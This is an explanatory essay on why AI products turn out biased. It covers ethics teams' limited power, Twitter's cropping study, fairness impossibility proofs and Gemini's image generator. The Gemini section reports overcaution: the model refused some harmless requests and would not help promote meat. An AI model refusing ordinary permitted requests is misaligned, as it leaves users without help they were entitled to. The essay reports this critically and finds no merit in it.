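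Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified. A system selects 40 of the qualified men, 20 of the qualified women and nobody else. It selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, so it passes a test of equal opportunity. But it selects 40% of all men and only 20% of all women, so it does badly on disparate impact. A team that confuses the two measures may call the system fair without knowing which kind of fairness it has measured.

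Some practitioners made worse mistakes. In a 2022 study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring applicants' or users' sex, an approach that Amazon's experience should have discredited. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit meant to expose bias without understanding the measures, then tried to justify a model with the ones they picked.

More than 100 papers reported that tools and guidelines didn't fit the work. *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI* (Gupta, 2021) had summarised a similar complaint five years before the review, that many tools came without instructions for applying them, adapting them or fixing them when they went wrong. Deng and colleagues found that most tools test a model's output and give little help with labelling data or choosing what to predict. Standard fairness software is also better suited to systems that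 sort people into categories than to chatbots, whose answers are open-ended. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed tools for a particular application, industry or stage of development.

These findings support the view that engineers lacked methods, but companies could have done more with the methods they had. Free fairness software was available for years before it was widely used, and teams often lacked the staff, time and authority to use it. Google's alarming AI Overviews illustrate both problems. In 2022 Microsoft's Standard already recommended CheckList, a tool that can generate many test sentences from templates. Running 20 templates for 195 nationalities, 50 times each, would take 195,000 queries, which is a small job for a search company, but someone would first have had to think of a template about being alone with a person.

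### The challenge to the idea of a gap

Some scholars reject the idea that principles are finished before engineers apply them. Ruster and Davis, who studied three AI start-ups, described principles and practice as "integrated, nonlinear, and dynamically evolving" (quoted in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, *Engaged AI Governance*, 2026). On this account, people partly discover what a principle means by working on a product, so they can't settle its meaning before handing it to engineers.

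*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) makes a similar case from 14 interviews with people who design or govern AI systems used against human trafficking. The interviewees were broadly committed to fighting exploitation but disagreed about what that required. One disagreement, which better engineering would not have settled, was about privacy. The developer of a chatbot for possible victims took privacy to mean storing as little as possible, because an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot had no accounts, a quick-exit button and sessions that reset after two hours of inactivity. An investigator took privacy to mean keeping collected data secure, and was willing to use any personal data that might reveal exploitation.

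Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four ways an ethical concern can get lost. People may not notice it, or they may notice it but prioritise something else. They may want to act but lack the resources or authority. Or they may build in a response that is too narrow or doesn't last. A fairness metric is of little use in the first case, because people haven't recognised that there is anything to measure. When the researchers asked one interviewee whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, the interviewee had nothing to add.

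If these scholars are right, ethical review has to begin with technical choices that may not seem to raise ethical questions. At Amazon, a reviewer would have questioned the decision to train a model on past CVs before anyone looked for biased words. Companies would also involve the people a product may harm before settling its purpose. Microsoft's 2022 Standard recommended working with members of affected groups but did not require it.

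Audits would change too, because some of the most important choices can't be seen in the finished product. One team in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study considered collecting workers' photographs to tell apart people with similar names, then decided that the risk of harm was too great. An auditor who saw only the finished tool would not know that the team had considered this. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore want developers to record the concerns they raised and the alternatives they rejected.

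Their study is small, relies on people's accounts of their own work and doesn't cover the consumer products of the largest companies. It shows how committed people can reach different conclusions, but not how often this explains a biased product. Letting practice define the principle is also risky, because a company could decide after a bad test result that "fairness" had meant something easier all along. This is close to Munn's complaint about meaningless principles. Changing the meaning is harder if the team sets a threshold before testing.

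Engineers may still treat such a threshold as paperwork. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos held a workshop at a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was also the AI governance officer. The team discussed 14 requirements drawn from the European Union's AI Act. Developers prioritized those they thought would help users or their own work, and regarded those aimed at verification as box-ticking. The evidence comes from one small company, studied by an insider, but it suggests that engineers are more likely to take a fairness test seriously if they understand whom it protects.

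## The view that ethics staff lack the power to change products

On this view, companies release biased products because the staff who find the faults can only advise managers who have other targets to meet. Suppose a dictation service fails its fairness test three weeks before launch, and the repair needs two months of new recordings. The ethics staff recommend waiting, but the product manager, whose bosses care most about launch dates and user numbers, is free to ignore the advice. Everyone involved may be sincere. Better tests wouldn't help much, since the test in this example found the fault.

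Executives decide how much authority ethics staff have, so critics could call a powerless ethics team a form of ethics washing. But the two explanations suggest different remedies. A company that only wants to look responsible will probably find a way around any new procedure. If executives mean well but reward the wrong things, changing who approves a launch or what managers' promotions depend on should change the products.

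### What ethics staff told researchers

Much of the evidence comes from interviews. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues spoke in late 2019 to 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. All did some work on responsible AI, but 11 volunteered outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues carried out 25 interviews, mainly with current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. Four interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics.

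Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but then said they had no time before the launch. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were most disruptive. Consultations went better at the design stage, when the advice could still shape the product. Ethics staff sometimes had to persuade a product team to pay for new data and labels out of its own budget. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team against a colleague's launch.

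One director who didn't work on ethics said he had never needed his company's fairness team. He argued that a small team couldn't keep auditing every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He was right that the job is too big for a small team, but that is a reason to require fairness tests in every product team's launch review, with specialists available for hard cases.

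Some product managers may not know that their company has ethics staff. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six replies are too few to estimate how common this is.

Companies also reward results they can count, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its product unchanged than by making it more responsible. He never saw evidence that concrete. The company required proof that ethics staff could rarely provide, but it did not require proof that a product was harmless before launching it.

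Such evidence may not exist even when a repair is worthwhile. Suppose a two-month delay costs a company $2 million in revenue and prevents $10 million of harm to the public, a net gain to society of $8 million. The company's accounts will show the $2 million loss but hardly any of the benefit, unless the people harmed stop using the product, sue or attract publicity.

Rakova and colleagues found that publicity was the strongest incentive for many organisations. Some staff asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Others argued that problems cost less to fix before a launch than after it. Both arguments present an ethical problem as a business problem. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees did the same, rarely using the word "fairness" with product teams and offering to help them make a better product. This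 approach should work well for speech recognition, where a system that recognises more people's speech is plainly better. It is less useful against bias that most customers don't notice, such as uneven delivery of job advertisements.

Ethics staff without formal authority depend on knowing whom to persuade, so frequent reorganisations hurt them more than most other employees. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects the company had already tried.

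Ethics staff also risk their own careers. A man who had started the AI ethics work at one company left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel its launch, and he had no protection if he did. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work and the most likely to speak up. Some of the volunteers in the earlier study had trouble getting credit for their ethics work in performance reviews.

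These accounts are consistent with each other and with Deng and colleagues' 2026 review, which found that teams often lacked the staff, time and authority to test for bias. But both groups of researchers found many of their interviewees through referrals, and Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many of the others refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The people who weren't interviewed may have had worse experiences or less to complain about. Product managers might also say that some of the advice they ignored was vague or mistaken, and neither study tracked what happened to individual recommendations. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that clients didn't implement. An auditor needed only one such experience to count, so the survey doesn't show how often companies ignore advice.

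A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses, and they mostly liked the system. Other interviewees pointed out that companies already had formal checks for security and privacy, and wanted the same for ethics.

Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held went further, and asked for the power to veto AI systems without being overruled. With that power, the ethics staff in the dictation example would not have had to plead with the product manager. But a veto could also keep a useful product from everyone because of a small gap between groups, and reasonable people disagree about how large a gap is acceptable. A weaker rule would let a senior executive overrule the ethics staff, but only by giving reasons in writing. The executive would then have something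 to lose if the product caused harm.

### Headcounts and budgets

Companies can answer these complaints by pointing to the people they employ and the money they spend. The largest figures are Meta's, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave in testimony to the US Senate in January 2024. Microsoft published a count of its "responsible AI community" the same year, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) added some detail. Google announced a hiring plan in May 2021, and DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gives the most recent number for its staff.

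| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, May 2021 | 200 researchers | A plan to double the responsible AI team in the following years |
| Google, August 2026 | About 90 people | The AI responsibility team at Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft, end of 2023 | More than 400 people, up from 350 six months earlier | Everyone in the responsible AI community, more than half of them full-time |
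| Microsoft, 2026 | Nearly 20,000 people trained | Engineers, policymakers and customers |
| Meta, January 2024 | About 40,000 people, and more than $20 billion since 2016 | Safety and security work across the company, including content moderation |

None of these figures covers only work on bias. Meta's $20 billion covers the removal of illegal posts and fake accounts, along with many other tasks, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a budget for reducing bias in AI. A company could double that spending without anyone checking whether its advertising system shows jobs to men and women equally.

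Microsoft's count is closer to the subject, but the growth from 350 to 400 included existing employees as well as new hires. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, guessed in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) that the 400 amounted to about 300 full-time jobs. It compared them with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023 and concluded that at most 4% of the company's AI workforce worked on responsibility. If the 400 amounted to 200 full-time jobs, the share would be under 3%. Both percentages are rough, and responsibility work includes security and many other subjects besides bias.

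The two Google figures can't show whether the company kept its promise to expand, because they are for different teams, five years apart. Other Google employees also review products, including those who run the launch reviews described in the company's 2026 progress report.

Microsoft's newer figures mostly measure activity. The 20,000 people it trained include customers. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft also says that more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on security threats to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The report lists "fair representation of people" among the subjects of the company's new benchmarks but gives no staff number for it.

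On this view, even an exact count of the staff who work on bias would leave out what matters most, their power to change products. Ten reviewers who can delay a launch may prevent more harm than 400 advisers who can't. More useful figures would be the number of products reviewers sent back because of bias, how long the delays lasted, and how often executives overruled the reviewers.

### Teams that companies closed or moved

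Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI group, and both helped write the proposal for internal audits that Raji and colleagues published in January 2020. Gebru left that December after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models, including the biases they absorb from their training text. Google had told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, wrote that the paper ignored relevant research and fell short of the company's standards. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. According to news reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

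The dispute suggests that even the leaders of a well-known ethics group had little protection when they criticised a technology that mattered to the company. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Gebru when they described the risks of their own jobs. But the dispute was about publishing research, so it isn't evidence that Google ignored a fault in a particular product. Google put another executive, Marian Croak, in charge of responsible AI, and she announced the plan to double the team.

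Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's principles. It had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a leaked recording of a meeting about the reorganisation, a Microsoft vice president told the team that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. The vice president said most of the team would move into product groups. Microsoft closed what was left of the team in March 2023, during broader layoffs.

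This is some of the best evidence for the view, because an executive openly linked the loss of an ethics team to the pressure to launch. But Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules, and the wider community grew later that year. Microsoft's 2026 report describes "champions" in the product groups who help apply those rules, and a Responsible AI Council that meets senior leaders every quarter. Scott leads the council with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Ethics staff therefore have the access to top executives that many interviewees wanted, but one of those executives also had a strong interest in shipping quickly.

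Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. In 2021 the company, then called Facebook, had named this team when it explained how it would make its products fair. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to work on responsible AI.

The argument for such moves is good. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had the most influence when they joined a project early, which is easier for people who sit with the engineers than for a separate team. Product engineers also know their own models best. But an ethics specialist who joins a product group may then report to the manager whose launch a bad test result would delay, and the company may lose the only people whose job was to compare faults across products. Specialists could keep some independence by reporting to someone outside the group. The moves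 at Microsoft and Meta would be more reassuring if the companies had said who would decide the specialists' pay and promotion.

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and social risks. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. Automatic checks could cover the many products that a small review team never sees. But the checks rely on answers from product teams, which may not recognise the risks covered by the questionnaire.

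In 2026 Microsoft said it had updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which addresses one of the fears ethics staff had described. The largest recent change was at Google. In late August DIGITIMES reported that the company was moving its AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that they also worried about losing access.

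Google did the opposite of Microsoft and Meta, moving specialists away from the people who build the models. Their new managers won't be responsible for launching those models, which could make it easier to object to one. But people who manage a company's relations with governments also have reasons to prefer good news. The move came in the same month as the complaints about AI Overviews, but DIGITIMES described it as part of a wider reorganisation, and there is no sign that either event caused the other.

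### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter dropped a biased feature after users complained, and its ethics team published the evidence. From 2018 the company cropped photos automatically to make them a consistent size and fit more tweets on the screen. A model trained on records of where people look in pictures scored each part of a photo by how likely people were to look at it. The software then cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point.

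In September 2020 users noticed that Twitter's image-cropping software seemed to prefer white faces. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* described the software picking a white man over his Black colleague in a photo of a video call, and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell over Barack Obama in another photo.

Twitter had already tested for this by putting pairs of faces side by side and recording which one the model selected, according to its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). The company compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian ones, and men with women, 200 times each, and found no racial or gender bias.

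The company then ran a larger study. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, used photos of celebrities, divided into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared every pair of groups 10,000 times. An unbiased model would have chosen each group 50% of the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gave the main results:

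| Comparison | Group the model preferred | How often it chose that group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

Twitter's first test was too small to detect a racial gap of this size reliably. If the model chooses white faces 54% of the time, 200 trials will produce about 108 white faces and 92 Black ones, a difference that chance alone often produces. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error was about seven percentage points, so the test had only about a one-in-five chance of finding the gap. It had about a six-in-ten chance of finding the larger gap between women and men. With 10,000 trials, the margin of error falls to one point. The first test also didn't compare white women with Black women, where the racial gap was widest.

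The one-point margin applies only to this collection of photos. The researchers had just 213 pictures of white women and used them repeatedly, so the gaps could be different in the photos people post. In an interview with Tech Brew (2021), Yee called the study "pretty limited in scope" and said it had oversimplified race as Black and white.

Yee and colleagues suggested that the software may have favoured white people because most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, which may have made lighter skin stand out. When they scored each photo on its own instead of joining two together, the preference for white men turned into one for Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. An outsider who had tested the software on faces against a white background also found that it favoured Black people. Yee and colleagues considered this explanation plausible but unproven, and they didn't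 regard it as an excuse.

The cropping rule amplified small differences in score. If one face scored 0.51 and another 0.50, the crop always centred on the first, so when thousands of people shared the same photo, every copy showed the same face. The researchers considered choosing the centre at random, with higher-scoring points more likely to be chosen, which would have reduced this effect but made the crops unpredictable.

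They also looked into complaints that the software cropped photos to women's bodies. In a sample of 100 photos of each sex, the crop missed the head no more than three times, usually because the software had selected something like the number on a sports shirt. They found no sign that the model favored women's bodies. But they pointed out that someone who sees a photo cropped to a woman's chest doesn't know that a number caused the crop, and that the picture can demean the woman either way.

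Yee and colleagues recommended removing the automatic crop where possible, because even if it had favored each group equally often, the software could not have taken a photo's meaning into account and users would still have had no say in how it presented them. In May 2021 Twitter began showing photos of standard proportions in full on its phone apps. The company concluded that people make the best decisions about how to crop an image. This was a more thorough fix than suppression because it took the decision away from the model, though unusually long or wide photos still had to be handled another way.

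Twitter had published the code along with the study, and that August it offered prizes to outsiders who could find more faults. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* described the competition as the first of its kind. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, received $3,500 for showing that the model amplified social expectations of beauty, according to The Next Web (2021). The model favoured slim, young faces with light or warm skin and stereotypically feminine features. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* reported that other entrants found biases against people with white or grey hair and against Arabic script. Twitter's own study had measured none of these biases, which is a good argument for letting outsiders choose some of the tests.

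Rumman Chowdhury, who had co-written the interview study with Rakova, led the ethics team. Her team had advantages that many people in that study lacked. Twitter let it publish unflattering results, and one of the cropping study's three authors came from the group that improved Twitter's models for handling images and other content. TechPoint, an organisation that had recently hosted a Twitter executive as a speaker, described the team as having left a "research silo" to work alongside product teams.

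But the team's findings don't seem to have caused the main decision. Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping in October 2020, when its own tests still showed no bias, and it began trying out uncropped photos two months before it published the study. Users had already made the problem a priority. The study mattered more because it gave Twitter a reason not to settle for adjusting the model and let outsiders check the company's work.

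Twitter also gave up little by making the change. Photos became less consistent in size, but users liked seeing them in full. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch praised the experiment in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, but noted that the cropping software was relatively unimportant and that Twitter had offered only $7,000 in prizes. A proposal to remove the system that ranked tweets or matched advertisements to users would have been a much harder test of the team's power.

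Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half of its staff within days. VentureBeat reported that the cuts included the entire ethics team. The cuts were too broad to prove that Musk singled out ethics, though the team had expected to be laid off. According to Business Insider, former employees said they had hurried to publish their remaining research before the takeover. Berkman Klein Center (2023), a Harvard research centre where Chowdhury was a fellow, quoted her as saying that people mistook such work for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific.

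The team's influence had depended on public attention and on executives who let it publish. Musk dismissed Twitter's top executives as soon as he took over, and no law or company rule guaranteed that the team's work would continue under a new owner.

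## The view that no agreed standard of fairness exists to be met

Twitter's researchers had a simple target for their cropping software, because two people in a photo have an equal claim to stay in the picture. Most products don't have such an obvious target. A lender, an advertising system or an image generator can treat two groups equally in several ways, but one kind of equality often rules out another. A company that promises to "avoid unfair bias" may meet one reasonable definition of fairness and still face reasonable complaints from people who hold a different one. Better tools would help its engineers measure each kind of fairness, but the engineers would still have to choose which kind to aim for.

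### Why a lender can't pass every fairness test

The best-known dispute of this sort concerned COMPAS, software that estimates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) checked data on 6,150 defendants and found that both claims held up. She also showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, software that satisfies Northpointe's test must make errors at different rates for the two groups.

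A made-up example shows why. A lender uses software to predict which applicants would default on a loan, and refuses everyone the software flags. One thousand people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 500 would default, a base rate of 50%. In group B, 200 would default, a base rate of 20%. The software treats the groups identically by two measures. In each group, it catches 80% of the future defaulters, which is its true-positive rate, and 80% of the people it flags would default, which is its precision.

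In group A the software flags 500 people, 400 of them (80%) correctly. The other 100 would have repaid, so the lender wrongly refuses 20% of the group's 500 reliable borrowers. In group B it flags 200 people, 160 of them (also 80%) correctly. The other 40 would have repaid, so the lender wrongly refuses 5% of that group's 800 reliable borrowers. A reliable borrower in group A is therefore four times as likely to be refused a loan as one in group B.

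Chouldechova's equation gives the same result for any base rate:

false-positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true-positive rate

Group A: (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20

Group B: (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05

Only the first term differs between the groups. It is the ratio of future defaulters to reliable borrowers, which is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

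The lender could equalise the false-positive rates, but only by giving up one of the other two equalities.

| Lender's choice | Precision (A, B) | Defaulters caught (A, B) | Reliable borrowers refused (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the original system | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% |
| Refuse more of group B | 80%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |
| Refuse fewer of group A | 80%, 80% | 20%, 80% | 5%, 5% |

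If the lender refuses more of group B, another 120 reliable people are denied loans and nobody in group A benefits. If it refuses fewer of group A, 75 more reliable people there get loans, but the lender then also lends to 400 people who will default. Under all three choices, the lender refuses one group more often than the other, so all three would do badly on disparate impact. Chouldechova thought equal rates were suitable for jobs and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

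The conflict arises only if the base rates differ and the software wrongly flags some people. If it never flagged a reliable borrower, the false-positive rate would be zero in both groups. Both conditions held for COMPAS. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal true-positive rates, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

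Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three demands on such scores. The first, calibration, requires that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% default. The second is that people who will default have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who will repay have the same average score in both groups. The paper proves that a system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups default at the same rate.

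The lender's numbers show how the proof works. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the averages must be 0.5 and 0.2. Let x be the average score of future defaulters and y the average score of reliable borrowers, with the same values in both groups:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the software would have to give every future defaulter a score of 100% and every reliable borrower a score of zero. No real lender can do this. Even coming close to meeting all three demands requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies to any way of producing the scores, so replacing the software with a loan officer wouldn't solve the problem.

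Kleinberg and colleagues gave advertising as another example. If men click on football advertisements more often than women do, a calibrated system may give an interested woman a lower score than an equally interested man. Meta could face the same problem when it tries to distribute job advertisements more equitably.

These proofs are good reason to believe a company that says it can't pass every fairness test, but they don't justify its choice of test, and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one. The proofs also take the base rates as given. COMPAS predicts reoffending, but the records mostly show arrests. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. Software can then be perfectly calibrated to the arrests and still reproduce that unfairness.

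### Google's Gemini image generator

Image generators raise a different problem, because their designers have to decide what people in a picture should look like when the user hasn't said. There are no false-positive rates to compare, since the generators don't predict anything about a real person.

In early February 2024 Google let users of its Gemini app create images of people. Users soon found that the app tended not to draw white people and drew racially diverse Nazis. Google paused the feature within three weeks. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke".

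Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained in the blog post *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Google's users come from all over the world, he wrote, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

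This account of the fault is plausible, but it leaves out how the feature passed Google's checks before launch. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). He promised better launch processes, evaluations and red teaming, which suggests he thought the existing ones were inadequate.

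Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI group, argued in Time magazine that Google had misapplied AI ethics. She thought the team was right to worry about showing too many white people in neutral or positive roles, but wrong to use one rule for every request. In her view, a team should list the ways people are likely to use a product, including for historical pictures, and work out what could go wrong in each. Mitchell guessed that the staff who were best at this had too little power. She also suggested that Google had guarded against a bias in favour of white people because its earlier photo-labelling scandal made that danger easy to foresee.

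Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, blamed Google's political culture. He first thought the company was merely afraid of criticism, but changed his mind after seeing Gemini's written answers, which he thought had a consistent political viewpoint. The app wouldn't help promote meat, and it said it was hard to say whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had done more harm. Thompson contrasted colour-blindness, which gives people the same opportunities regardless of race, with the belief that outcomes must also be equal. He suspected that some people at Google held the second belief and felt obliged to press it on users. He wanted the company to remove them and the managers who had let them do it, up to and including Pichai.

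Neither writer had inside knowledge of the launch. Gemini's written answers are some evidence of a political slant, but a slant can come from the training text or clumsy attempts to avoid offence, so it doesn't show what Google's employees intended. Mitchell's guess about who had power is just as hard to check.

Thompson and Mitchell agreed about more than their tone suggests. Both thought the historical pictures were wrong. Thompson quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who called a request for Vikings "the base case, not an edge case", which is close to Mitchell's point about foreseeable use. Thompson could also understand wanting variety in imagined scenes. They disagreed over whether Google had pursued a good aim badly or should not have been pursuing it at all, which more accurate pictures would not settle.

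### The US government's standard for unbiased AI

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order on the large language models that federal agencies buy. It criticizes an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name Google, but the description fits Gemini.

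Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers that admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in political judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A vendor can therefore meet part of this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model.

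The order counts the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as an example of DEI, which would seem to cover Google's tuning of Gemini to vary the football players. Google meant the tuning to prevent bias, but under the order it is a form of bias. The order also condemns discrimination by race or sex, so both sides can say they oppose discrimination. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation (2025), in its own *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, called the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

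The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. It repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask vendors for basic documents, such as a model card and rules on acceptable use, and may ask for the results of bias tests. One suggested test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. For instance, a tester could ask for the cases for and against a tax cut and compare how readily the model argues each side. The memo sets no passing score. It also lets agencies ask what a vendor changed to satisfy another government's rules, so officials evidently expect some of those rules to conflict with the order's principles.

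The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the memo doesn't ban any particular model and mainly requires disclosure. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo on the legal site Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, had more trouble writing the principles into a contract. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to its draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA (2026) described a letter from the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM. The alliance argued that the draft relied on vague standards and that language models, which produce probable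 answers, can't be perfectly accurate. It proposed requiring commercially reasonable efforts.

The GSA accepted much of this. The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in political judgements. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and can stop using it at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, said the changes showed "how unworkable" the original requirement was.

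The order is still in force. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it, and the GSA has not yet begun the formal rulemaking that will follow its clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. On 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for applying the two principles and told them compliance was mandatory, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

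These rules cover only what the government buys. They could still affect consumer products, because the US government is the world's largest buyer and companies often sell versions of the same model to the government and the public. There is no good evidence yet that any company has changed a consumer product because of the rules.

The companies were right that no one can enforce a word like "unbiased" in a contract without a test, but their own promises have the same weakness. A company decides what its own promises mean, while under a contract the government would decide, and a company that guessed wrong could lose the sale.

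### Failures that are wrong by every standard

Nobody has proposed a definition of fairness under which a photo app should label people with insults, or a search engine should advise calling emergency services because the user is alone with an African, so a company can't excuse such failures by pointing out that philosophers disagree about fairness. Even the Gemini affair began with pictures that Google, Mitchell and Thompson all considered wrong.

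The impossibility proofs are also a poor excuse, because a company can still reduce its errors. Suppose the lender collects better data and raises both precision and the true-positive rate from 80% to 95%. It would then wrongly refuse 5% of reliable borrowers in group A and 1.25% in group B, instead of 20% and 5%. Both groups would be better off, and the gap between them would shrink from 15 percentage points to 3.75. Similarly, a dictation service can add recordings of a neglected dialect without making more mistakes with other people's speech. Much of the work of reducing bias is like this, and a company can do it without first settling what fairness means.

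This objection shows that the view can't explain biased products in general, but disagreement about fairness still affects how far a repair should go. After the lender improves its data, reliable borrowers in group A are still four times as likely as those in group B to be denied a loan, so someone who measures the gap as a ratio would see no progress.

The same question arises with image generators. Suppose 90% of a country's nurses are women, and a generator draws women in 99 of every 100 pictures of a nurse. People who want pictures to match reality and people who want them to counter stereotypes can agree that 99 is too many, but the first group would stop the correction at 90, while the second might continue to 50. Critics will accuse the company of reinforcing a stereotype if it stops at 90 and of distorting the facts if it continues to 50. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly concluded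 that nearly all risk scores are open to some reasonable charge of bias.

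## Could the failures in image recognition have been found and repaired?

In May 2015, Google released its Photos app, which labelled the people, places and things in users' pictures. Within a few months, a Black software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that it had labelled photos of him and a Black friend as "gorillas". Disagreement about fairness can't explain a mistake like that. Which of the other explanations fits best depends on whether Google could have found the fault before release and what it could have done afterwards.

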